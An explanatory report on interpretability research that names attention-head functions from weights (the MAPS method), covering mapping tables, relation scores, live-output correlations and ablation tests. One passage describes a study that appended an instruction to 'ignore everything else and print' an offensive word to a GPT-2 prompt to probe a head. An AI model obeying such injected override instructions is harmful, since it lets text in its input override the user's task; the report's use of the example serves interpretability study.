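# Using language models to name what attention heads do from their weights

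## What attention heads are and why a language model is asked to explain them

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network used by most current language models. It moves information from one word of a text to another. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and nobody decides in advance what each one will do. Training adjusts the numbers inside the heads until the whole model predicts text well. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, then try to find out what each head does. Some now show another language model evidence about a head and ask it to describe the head's function in ordinary words.

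Evidence of what an attention head does can come from texts on which the head is active or from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) presents MAPS, a method that uses only the weights.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a language model scores every possible continuation, and a good model gives "Paris" a high score. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and Meta's Llama-3.1 has about 130,000. All five words in the example are common enough to be single tokens, but a rarer place name might take up two or three.

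Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix E. The row is a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model looks up the row for each of the sentence's five tokens, so it starts with one vector at each position. At the end, a second matrix, the unembedding U, turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The score for "Paris" as the next token comes from the vector at "is", the last position.

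A language model's layers sit between the embedding and the unembedding. Pythia 6.9B, an open model often used in research, has 32 layers, and Llama-3.1 70B has 80. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added at that position. The stream carries each layer's results to the next but does no processing itself.

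Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds each token and unembeds it again. At the position of "is", this model can use only the vector for "is", so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow "is", as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Adding MLP blocks would not help, because they also work on one position at a time. To predict "Paris", a transformer needs information from the position of "France" at the position of "is", and the attention heads move it there.

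### The two jobs of a head

A head has to choose which tokens to draw on and what to write from them, and a different matrix governs each choice.

The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends. At the position of "is", the head compares the vector there with the vector at every position up to and including its own, computes a score for each, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the head puts 0.8 on "France" and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other four tokens. The value-output matrix, W_VO, determines what the head writes. The head averages the five vectors using those weights, multiplies the average by W_VO, and adds the product to the residual stream at "is".

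In symbols, let the rows of a matrix X be the vectors of the n tokens, and let H be the number of heads in the layer. Then

A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ / √(d/H))

Y = A X W_VO

After the model blocks out later positions, softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. A holds these attention weights, and Y holds what the head writes at each position. Elhelo and Geva use this form, which leaves out some constant terms called biases. The head's two weight matrices each have d rows and d columns, but each is the product of two much narrower matrices, so a single head works in a small part of the available space, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Many papers reverse the letters of W_VO. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, calls it the OV matrix.

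Elhage and colleagues pointed out two facts about this algebra that matter for the rest of this report. First, the heads of a layer act independently and their outputs add up, so one can study a head on its own. Second, where a head attends can be separated from what it writes. Once the weight on "France" is fixed, the contribution of "France" to the output depends only on the vector at that position and on W_VO.

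Two heads can therefore look alike in a plot of their attention weights and still do different things. One might attend from "is" to "France" and write something that raises the score of "Paris". Another might attend to the same token with the same weight but raise the score of "France" itself, which means it copies the token. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) makes the broader point that anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, but the vector that the head carries across need not correspond to anything a person can name. In the context of MAPS, a head's operation means this harder part, the tokens that the head promotes in response to the tokens it reads.

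### Evidence from inputs and evidence from weights

Researchers usually study a head by running the model on chosen texts. They can plot where the head attends, or multiply its output by the unembedding matrix U to see which tokens that output favours. A stronger test is ablation, which means switching the head off and checking what the model can no longer do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common forms. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which lowers the risk of feeding later layers values that never occur in normal use.

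If a researcher zeroes one head at the position of "is" and the model stops answering "Paris", that head was contributing to the answer. If the model still answers "Paris", the result is less conclusive, because another head may do the same work. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing either of two redundant parts can have little effect while removing both has a large one. Zeroing a head, a form of ablation, is still better evidence than an attention plot. In studies they review, researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the model's predictions, and often found that removing a strongly attended token made little difference.

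All of this depends on the choice of texts, and Elhelo and Geva see three drawbacks in that. A head can behave differently on different inputs, so any selection of texts may miss some of its functions. Someone who tests heads only on sentences about capitals may find the head that supplies "Paris" and never learn what it does with verbs. Thorough coverage might require running the model over its entire training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible for outsiders when the developer has not released the corpus.

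The remaining drawback is that the examples that activate a part of a model can mislead the people who read them. Elhelo and Geva cite, among others, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of neurons, the single numbers that make up a model's internal vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they reported historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set alone would have supported a confident description of the neuron, but a different one each time.

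Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across 25 randomly chosen neurons and four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also tested random directions in the same space, which there is no reason to expect to be meaningful. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. A pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the unit represents that pattern. The experiment tested neurons, not heads, but one cause the researchers identified also applies to heads, which is that any single corpus covers a narrow slice of possible sentences.

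Analysing the weights avoids these problems. Anyone who has the model has all of its weights, and multiplying E, W_VO and U together gives a table that scores every token in the vocabulary against every other, without any input text. But the table may not match what the running model does. W_VO determines what a head would write if it attended to "France", while W_QK determines whether it does, and MAPS leaves W_QK aside, as Elhelo and Geva acknowledge. By the middle layers, the vector at "France" is also no longer the bare embedding used in the table, because earlier layers have added to it. A finding from the weights is therefore a prediction about the head's behaviour that still has to be checked.

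### Why the reader is a language model

Pythia 6.9B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Llama-3.1 70B has 64 in each of its 80 layers, or 5,120 in total. Spending ten minutes on each head of the larger model would take a person more than 850 hours, and ten minutes is little time to study a table with billions of entries.

One way to avoid all this reading is to list operations and have a computer check each head for each of them. Elhelo and Geva also did this, using a list of 20 operations such as country to capital, verb to past tense and word to first letter. In GPT-2 xl, the largest model of its family, 250 of the 1,200 heads matched at least one operation. The result doesn't show what the other 950 do, because the check can only detect operations that someone thought to list. When Elhelo and Geva gave extracts from the tables to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model,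 and asked it to describe any pattern, it described operations that were not on the list, including one that replaces a period of time with the next longer one, such as day with month and month with year.

In this set-up, the explainer model writes explanations of the subject model's parts. Before MAPS, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons of GPT-2 XL from the text excerpts that activated them most strongly, the kind of evidence that Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned about. More recently, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) addressed the other half of the head, using a language model to write short programs that imitate where heads attend. In MAPS, the explainer reads a list of words, each with the words that the head promotes for it, so it needs only to know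 about words, not about transformers.

### Plausible and faithful

The main difficulty is that an explainer nearly always produces an explanation that sounds sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. A description of an attention head is plausible if it fits the evidence shown to its reader, and faithful if it matches what the head does when the model runs.

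Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a computer's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also hold that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness at all, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. That seems right for a person who sees only the explanation and the evidence behind it, but researchers can still use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour and check whether the prediction is correct. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than requiring it to be perfect.

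In its summary of the research paper, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the neuron descriptions GPT-4 wrote scored poorly on OpenAI's own measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions further and found that even those in which GPT-4 had expressed the most confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

An explainer that works from weights can also go wrong by falling back on what is usually true. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small transformers, one on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding and gave the remaining weights to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which could do any computation on the numbers but could not run the network. When asked which heads continue a repeated sequence by copying, Claude included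 the right head in all 15 attempts, which Kundu confirmed by running the complete models. When asked what language the network had learned from, it answered "English" all 15 times, with a confidence of only 0.3 to 0.4, and was wrong in the ten attempts on the Python and Japanese models. Without those two models, the five correct answers about the English model could have been mistaken for evidence that Claude can identify the training language from the weights.

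Suppose an explainer reads an extract from a head's table and replies that the head maps countries to their capitals. The reply may fit only the extract. It may also hold for the rest of the table, or for what the head writes when the model is given "The capital of France is", and the model may even need this head to answer "Paris". Each of these further claims is stronger than the fit with the extract and needs its own evidence. Which of them has anyone established when an explainer names a head's operation?

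## How a head's weights become a table of word pairs

Before an explainer model can name a head's operation from its weights, someone has to turn the weights into words. Elhage and colleagues worked out how to do this for small transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs.

### From a head's output to the table

In the earlier example, the head attends from "is" to "France" with a weight of 0.8. "France" therefore contributes 0.8 times the vector at "France", multiplied by W_VO, to the head's output. The vector has d numbers and W_VO is a d × d matrix, so the product also has d numbers, which nobody can read directly. Multiplying the product by the unembedding U gives one score per token.

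The vector at "France" depends on the text and on the layer. To remove that dependence, put the token's bare embedding, e_France, in its place. The attention weight can go too, since a factor of 0.8 shrinks all the scores in proportion and leaves their order unchanged. What remains is

e_France W_VO U

This is a list of scores showing which tokens the head promotes when it reads "France". To get the list for every token at once, replace the single row e_France with the whole matrix E. The result is the mapping table:

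M = E W_VO U

If |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the shapes are

(|V| × |V|) = (|V| × d) (d × d) (d × |V|)

In GPT-2 small, d is 768 and |V| is about 50,000, so the table has about 2.5 billion entries. The entry in row s and column t is e_s W_VO u_t, where u_t is the column of U for token t. This entry measures how strongly the head promotes t when it reads s.

These billions of entries are determined by far fewer numbers. W_VO is the product of a matrix W_V with 64 columns and a matrix W_O with 64 rows, so the table is the product of E W_V and W_O U, which together have about 6.4 million entries. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the matrices in this factored form, because many calculations that are very slow on the full table are nearly instant on the factors.

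In a one-layer model without MLPs, the table almost fully describes what a head writes, because no earlier layer has added anything to the embeddings the head reads and its output goes straight to the unembedding. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to full pretrained models, mainly GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with an MLP in each.

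Dar and colleagues multiply by the transposed embedding matrix, Eᵀ, where the formula above has U. The two are identical in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (called tying). In a model that learns the two matrices separately, using Eᵀ would be wrong because it would measure how closely the head's output resembles the input embedding of "Paris", while the score of "Paris" as the next token depends on its column in U.

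The two can be quite different. In a model with no layers, for example, E U has to give "Obama" a high score after "Barack", but E Eᵀ is symmetric, so it would have to score "Barack" after "Obama" just as highly. Elhage and colleagues therefore use U for models with separate matrices, as does MAPS.

### Rows, columns and diagonals

A row of M shows what the head promotes for one input. If "Paris" is near the top of the row for "France", the head promotes "Paris" when it reads the embedding of "France". A column shows which inputs lead to one output, so the column for "Paris" might have high entries for "France" and "French". Identifying an operation requires a group of rows. If the rows for "France", "Egypt" and "Chile" have "Paris", "Cairo" and "Santiago" near the top, it is reasonable to say that the head maps countries to capitals.

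The diagonal of M pairs each token with itself. Keeping only the rows and columns for a set of names, such as "Anna", "John" and "Walt", leaves a small square block. If the entries on its diagonal are large and the others are small, the head copies names, because reading "Anna" raises the score of "Anna" and not of "John". The same head may show no such pattern for verbs, and an average over the whole diagonal could then hide the copying of names.

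Elhage and colleagues found copying hard to define, even with the table. They considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own score more than any other, but settled on a measure based on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted set of tokens that the head maps back onto itself, and a positive eigenvalue means that the set raises its own scores as a group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copy. They regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still cause some tokens to lower their own scores. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. The diagonal is a poor guide to that kind of copying because these heads don't reproduce individual tokens.

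### Scoring a relation chosen in advance

To check heads against their list of 20 operations, Elhelo and Geva treat each operation, such as country to capital, as a relation between words and score every head on it. Let D_R be a list of known pairs for relation R, and let m_s be the row of M for token s. The relation score is

φ_R(M) = (1 / |D_R|) Σ 1[t ∈ topk(m_s)]

where the sum runs over all pairs (s, t) in D_R. The bracket equals 1 if t is among the k highest entries in the row for s, and 0 otherwise. With four countries and k = 10, a head that has the right capital among its top ten tokens for three of them scores 0.75.

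A head may also lower the scores of particular tokens. A head that suppresses capitals would get a relation score of zero, the same as a head that has nothing to do with capitals. To detect suppression, Elhelo and Geva take the top k entries of −m_s, the same row with its signs reversed. These are the tokens whose scores the head lowers most.

The score depends on k and on which word pairs are tested. For most relations Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 (a small model from Microsoft), and to 25 in Llama-3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more ways to write the same word. Llama-3.1 has 13 tokens for "water", counting variants with capitals or punctuation and translations such as "Wasser" and "agua", and these can take up several of the top places. For copying they used a stricter k of 1, or 3 in Llama-3.1. They kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, because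 a country whose name takes two tokens has no row in the table. That left 43 pairs of countries and capitals for GPT-2 and 32 for Pythia.

A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. For country to capital in GPT-2, that means 7 of the 43 pairs. This is a low threshold for saying that a head "maps countries to capitals", although chance would rarely put a given capital among the top ten of 50,000 tokens. Elhelo and Geva were more concerned that the score might reflect similarities between the embeddings rather than anything the head had learned. To test this, they replaced the value-output matrices with random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed the threshold for some relation, compared with 250 real heads. In the other five models, no random matrices passed.

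This control shows that not just any matrix would pass. It is less convincing at ruling out the effect of similar embeddings, because a random matrix scrambles that similarity while a copying head preserves it. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are close enough, a head that merely copies could promote "Paris" along with "France" and be mistaken for one that maps countries to capitals.

### Choosing which entries to read

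Instead of scoring relations from a list, researchers can look for patterns in the table itself, but it has 2 to the power of |V| possible groups of rows, too many to search. Dar and colleagues read only the highest entries in each head's table, 50 pairs per head. After they removed pairs of identical tokens, the list for head 7 in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium included "Hug" with "Hughes" and "McC" with "McCain". Head 13 in layer 19 linked the first letter of a word to its last token, for example "G" to "vernment". Dar and colleagues picked these heads by hand from the model's 384, so the lists show that some heads have readable tables but not how many do.

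Elhelo and Geva see two problems with reading the highest entries. First, these entries may come from only a few tokens, so that the list describes a small part of what the head does. This happens to some extent in the list for head 13, where about a dozen of the 50 pairs contain "senal", a fragment of "arsenal". Second, a token with a long embedding gets large scores whatever the head does with it.

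MAPS therefore first selects the tokens on which the head has most effect, and only then reads the top entries in their rows. It measures the effect on token t by the saliency ratio

σ_t(W_VO) = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the ratio is the factor by which the head's matrix scales the embedding's length.

An invented example with two dimensions shows the difference. Let the embedding of "day" be (1, 0) and that of "the" be (0, 5). Let W_VO be the diagonal matrix diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first dimension and halves the second. In U, let the column for "month" be (1, 0) and that for "THE" be (0, 1).

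| Input token | Embedding | After W_VO | Score for "month" | Score for "THE" | Saliency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 / 1 = 2 |
| the | (0, 5) | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 |

The largest entry is 2.5, for "the" and "THE". It is large only because the embedding of "the" is five times as long as that of "day", and the head shrinks the embedding of "the" to half its length. Someone reading only the highest entries would wrongly conclude that the head capitalises words. Ranking by saliency ratio instead selects "day", which the head maps to "month".

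In real models, the two methods select almost entirely different pairs from the same table. Elhelo and Geva compared the two sets of pairs for the heads of GPT-2 xl using the Jaccard similarity, the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.01. At that similarity, two lists of 100 pairs would share about two. A description that fits one list perfectly may therefore fit almost none of the pairs in the other.

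The saliency ratio corrects for the length of the input embedding but ignores U. A token with a long column in U can therefore still appear high in many rows, and the ratio may select a token whose vector the head enlarges in a direction that hardly affects any word's score. Other researchers split the same matrices into singular vectors, which are orthogonal directions ordered by strength, and interpret those.

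### What the table leaves out

The table's largest omission is the query-key matrix, so it doesn't show when a head attends to a token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that helps to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The row for "keep" has high entries for both "mind" and "bay", but it doesn't show which ending belongs with which preposition. If the head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", it promotes both endings after each preposition, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models.

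The table also omits the biases. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a bias in its value vectors contributes the same amount to the output whatever the head attends to. Including it would add the same list of scores to every row. This could push the same few tokens towards the top of every row, but it couldn't make the head treat "France" differently from "Egypt".

Layer normalisation is harder to ignore. It is applied to each vector before a head reads it, and again to the residual stream before the unembedding. It subtracts the vector's average, divides by its spread, multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Dar and colleagues ignore it, arguing that normalising changes a vector's size but not its direction. That is true of the division, but the learned weights can change the direction by stretching some dimensions more than others.

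Elhage and colleagues handle this by multiplying the learned weights into the neighbouring matrices. Apart from biases, the table then leaves out only the division. The division multiplies a whole row by one positive number, which preserves the order within the row, so relation scores do not change. It can, however, change comparisons between rows. If the division brought both embeddings in the invented example to a length of 1, the entry for "day" and "month" would still be 2, but the entry for "the" and "THE" would fall to 0.5. In this respect the saliency ratio is closer to the running model than the raw table is.

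Some operations can't be written as pairs of tokens. One head that Elhage and colleagues describe attends to either the current token or the previous one, whatever those tokens are. The query-key matrix contains that preference for a position, but no entry of M can express it. Elhelo and Geva also mention idioms, whose meaning depends on several tokens together and so can't be represented by a single row.

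A head in an early layer may write information for later layers to use, rather than to affect the output tokens directly. According to Elhage and colleagues, embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers. In their two-layer models, some first-layer heads attend to the previous token and write information that second-layer heads use to compute where to attend. Multiplying that information by U still produces a ranked list of tokens, but the list may not show how later layers use the information. Elhelo and Geva suggest this may be why MAPS finds fewer relations in early layers.

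### Vectors that are no longer bare embeddings

Heads in later layers pose a different problem because the vectors they read have changed since the embedding. The derivation by Dar and colleagues gives one reason to expect the table to remain useful. They treat any vector in the residual stream as a set of scores over the vocabulary, obtained by multiplying the vector by Eᵀ. An inverse of Eᵀ would turn these scores back into the original vector. Multiplying that inverse by W_VO and then by Eᵀ therefore gives a matrix that converts the scores for a head's input into the scores for its output. On this view, the table still applies even if the head reads a mixture of many tokens.

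In practice, Dar and colleagues use E itself in place of the exact inverse, which takes them back to E W_VO Eᵀ. They do this because people only read the top of a list. They took 300 random vectors, kept only the 1,000 highest scores of each, and measured how closely the products between pairs matched the true products. The similarity was 0.83 with E and 0.10 with a standard exact inverse, but the exact inverse did better with much longer lists.

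Dar and colleagues also looked for evidence that weights deep inside a model relate to tokens. They compared versions of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for training. When they multiplied each model's weights by its own embedding matrix, the weights of a given layer in one version tended to match those of the same layer in another. Without that multiplication, the matches looked random. This is good evidence that the vocabulary gives the weights a common frame of reference. However, the test compared whole layers, and a layer can match its counterpart even if the table for one of its heads is misleading.

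Elhelo and Geva make a more direct correction, following earlier studies. They pass each token's embedding through the model's first MLP, including the layer normalisation before it, and then multiply by W_VO. Every head after the first layer reads a residual stream that already includes this MLP's output, so the corrected vector should be closer to what the head receives. The correction doesn't require running the model on text, because an MLP processes each position separately. It is unnecessary for heads in the first layer, which act before the MLP's output is added to the stream.

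The correction is partial because it leaves out whatever the first layer's heads bring in from other words and everything that later layers add. Elhelo and Geva got better results for Llama-3.1 70B without the correction, so they left it out for that model. They therefore chose the form of that model's table by its performance and not from the algebra.

One can also correct the output side by replacing U. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) argue that U may be the wrong decoder for middle layers, because training fits it only to the final residual stream. They trained a separate decoder, or lens, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each lens has the same shape as U and turns a head's output into scores over tokens. A lens has about 38 million parameters, so all 144 have about 5.5 billion, compared with roughly 160 million in the model. Training the 12 lenses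 for one layer took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

Unlike MAPS, Attention Lens analyzes a head's output on a particular text. In one test, Sakarvadia and colleagues asked GPT-2 small to correct the grammar of a sentence, and the lens for head 8 in layer 9 returned mostly punctuation and common words. When they added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". This head may supply words associated with something in the prompt.

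The lenses' training makes that reading less certain. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained each lens to turn a single head's output into scores as close as possible to the whole model's prediction, which also depends on all the other heads and the MLPs. A lens could therefore do well by learning which predictions usually accompany a certain head output, even if the head contributes little to them. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect that lenses should instead learn to relate a head's output to the model's input, and they call the choice of objective an open problem. They found the lenses' word lists richer than those from U, but they had not yet measured whether the lists were more faithful to what the heads contribute.

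## Whether the estimates match what heads do when the model runs

A relation score is computed from embeddings that have passed through at most one MLP, while a head in a running model reads vectors that many layers have changed. Elhelo and Geva therefore tested whether high-scoring heads do what their scores predict when the model runs. They compared each score with the head's output on real prompts and switched off high-scoring heads to see whether the model lost the corresponding ability.

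### The relations and the threshold

Of the 20 relations, five are algorithmic: copying a word, copying a name, giving a word's first letter, giving its last letter, and giving the year after a given year. Five depend on knowledge, such as country to capital, product to company and occupation to place of work. Eight are linguistic, including adjective to comparative, verb to past tense and word to antonym. The other two translate English words into French and Spanish. Elhelo and Geva took the word pairs from Wikidata, earlier datasets and ChatGPT, and checked the ChatGPT pairs by hand.

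The researchers scored every head in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For each model, they dropped any relation with 30 or fewer single-token pairs, so not every model kept all 20 relations. Only the Llama models kept the translation relations, for example. The smallest remaining sets have 32 pairs, so one pair in those sets changes the relation score by about three percentage points.

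Elhelo and Geva justify the 15% threshold partly by comparison with random matrices, only five of which reached it across all six models. A lower threshold would also have separated trained heads from random ones, but they wanted a head to cover a substantial share of the pairs before crediting it with a relation.

The random matrices differ from trained heads in rank, and training doesn't cause this difference. A head's value-output matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, so it has low rank, whereas a d × d matrix of random numbers has full rank. The product of two narrow random matrices would have been a closer control. The baseline shows that training put the relation into the table, but either control uses only weights, so neither can show whether the head promotes the same words when the model runs.

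### Comparing the scores with live outputs

For the pair England and London, Elhelo and Geva gave the model the text "This is a document about England" and recorded what each head wrote at the position of "England". They multiplied this output, y_s, by the unembedding U and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens, with the same k as before. Doing this for every pair gives a live score for head h:

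φ*_R(h) = (1 / |D_R|) Σ 1[t ∈ topk(y_s U)]

The formula is the same as for the relation score, except that the head's actual output replaces the row of the mapping table. Three other templates, such as "The story of England contains", were used to check that the result did not depend on the wording. None of the four templates prompts the model for a capital, so a head scores only if it promotes "London" when the text merely mentions England.

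They computed the live score in two ways. In the first, they made the head attend from "England" only to "England" itself. This removes the influence of the query-key matrix, and the main remaining difference from the table is that the vector at "England" contains everything the earlier layers have added. The score therefore tests whether an embedding is a good enough substitute for the real vector. In the second, the head spread its attention over the whole sentence as usual, so its output also included what it read from "document" or "about". This score also tests how much it matters that MAPS doesn't account for where the head attends.

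Both versions use vectors that occur in practice, which helps because a weight matrix may respond to directions along which real inputs hardly vary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) deals with this problem by weighting each direction by how much real data varies along it before comparing the weights of different heads. The mapping table has no such weighting, so the live outputs are a useful check on it.

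Each head now has two numbers for each relation, and the correlation across all heads measures how well one predicts the other. In Llama-3.1 8B, with attention restricted, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations. The exceptions were word to last letter (0.67), product to company (0.46) and work to location (0.44). The table gives some of Elhelo and Geva's results and the highest relation score any head reached.

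| Model | Relation | Correlation, attention restricted | Correlation, attention as usual | Highest relation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to homophone | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 xl | Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
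| GPT-2 xl | Name copying | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Copying | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Some correlations may be low because the model lacks suitable heads. No head in Llama-3.1 8B scores above 0.10 for work to location, so the live score has little to correlate with. This can't be the whole explanation, because the highest score for homophones is even lower, yet the correlation is 0.85.

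When the heads attended as usual, most correlations in Llama-3.1 8B changed little, but the correlation for mapping a word to its last letter fell to 0.36. Elhelo and Geva take this as a sign that a head may switch to another operation depending on the context. The drops were often larger in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, especially for copying. This may be partly because copying has the strictest test in these models. The copied word has to be the head's top token, and even a small contribution from another word in the sentence can displace it. The correlation for mapping a country to its capital, where the capital only has to be in the top ten, fell much less.

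The correlations support using the table to find the heads most likely to perform an operation, but not reading a score of 0.8 as "does this for 80% of countries". For example, if four heads have relation scores of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and live scores of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the live scores are only a quarter of the relation scores. Both scores also depend on U, so their agreement can't show that U is the right way to decode a head's output, which Sakarvadia and colleagues had questioned for middle layers.

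### Words that take several tokens

The relation scores come only from single-token words. If the scores generalize, one based on single-token countries should also predict what the head does with countries whose names span several tokens. Elhelo and Geva tested this with new word pairs for 11 relations in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, again using the prompt "This is a document about". The pairs for capitals covered 34 new countries in GPT-2 xl and 30 in Pythia.

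Counting the restricted and unrestricted versions separately gives 64 correlations. Of these, 53 were higher than with single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. The other 11 fell by up to 0.13 and stayed at 0.63 or above. For capitals in Pythia 12B, with attention as usual, the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.87.

This result is useful because none of the new words contributed to the relation scores. Earlier layers have presumably combined the pieces of a name by the time the head reads the last one. But the count of 53 only means that the table did about as well on long words as on short ones, and in some cases it did badly on both. For example, word to last letter in Pythia 12B counts as a success because its correlation only fell from 0.11 to 0.09.

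### Switching the heads off

A head may promote "Paris" when the input contains "France" even if the model doesn't depend on that head to produce the answer. To find out which heads the models depend on, Elhelo and Geva wrote prompts that require the model to apply one of 13 relations. Some are unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is". Others give examples, such as "hike->hiked; purchase-> purchased;", and then a new verb.

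They ranked the heads by relation score and, starting with the highest, set the output of one more head to zero at each step, then checked the model's answers. They did this only at the last position of the prompt, so a head zeroed at "is" could still affect the model through its output at "France". They stopped when accuracy reached zero, when no heads with a positive relation score remained, or when they had zeroed 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B).

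Removing so many heads might harm any of the model's abilities, so the researchers made two comparisons. In the first, they removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random, and averaged the results over five draws. In the second, they removed the original heads and tested the model on up to five control tasks. Each control task had to use another relation that shared fewer than 15% of those heads. Before any heads were removed, the model's accuracy on the control task also had to be within 20 percentage points of its accuracy on the target task.

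The clearest case is the capitals relation in Pythia 12B. Removing the identified heads reduced accuracy from 0.97 to 0.00, while removing random heads reduced it only to 0.95. Accuracy on the control tasks stayed at about 0.9. For each of the ten relations with usable results in this model, removing the identified heads reduced accuracy on the relation's task by at least 32% of its starting value, while removing random heads reduced it by at most 13%.

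| Model | Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B | Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Adjective to comparative | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.68, 0.51 |
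| Llama-3.1 8B | Country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Copying | 250 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.97, 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

The result for capitals in Llama-3.1 8B is in some ways more impressive than the one in Pythia 12B, although accuracy did not fall to zero. Only 19 of the model's 1,024 heads accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, and accuracy on the control tasks did not fall.

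Other rows are less convincing. In Pythia 6.9B, removing random heads halved accuracy on comparatives, so much of the damage was not specific to the relation. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the copying heads hurt the control tasks almost as much as it hurt copying. For four of the ten relations in Pythia 6.9B, no other relation qualified as a control, so the only comparison is with random heads.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives a reason to compare chosen heads with random heads and also to compare their effects on different tasks. Huang selected the five heads of GPT-2 small that mattered most for repeating a word sequence, then tested them on new sequences. Zeroing them had a far larger effect than zeroing random heads, including random heads from the same layers. But when Huang compared the effect on copying with the effect on arithmetic, the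 evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weak, and it was weaker still in a larger run. A larger effect than that of random heads therefore doesn't establish that a set of heads serves one task in particular.

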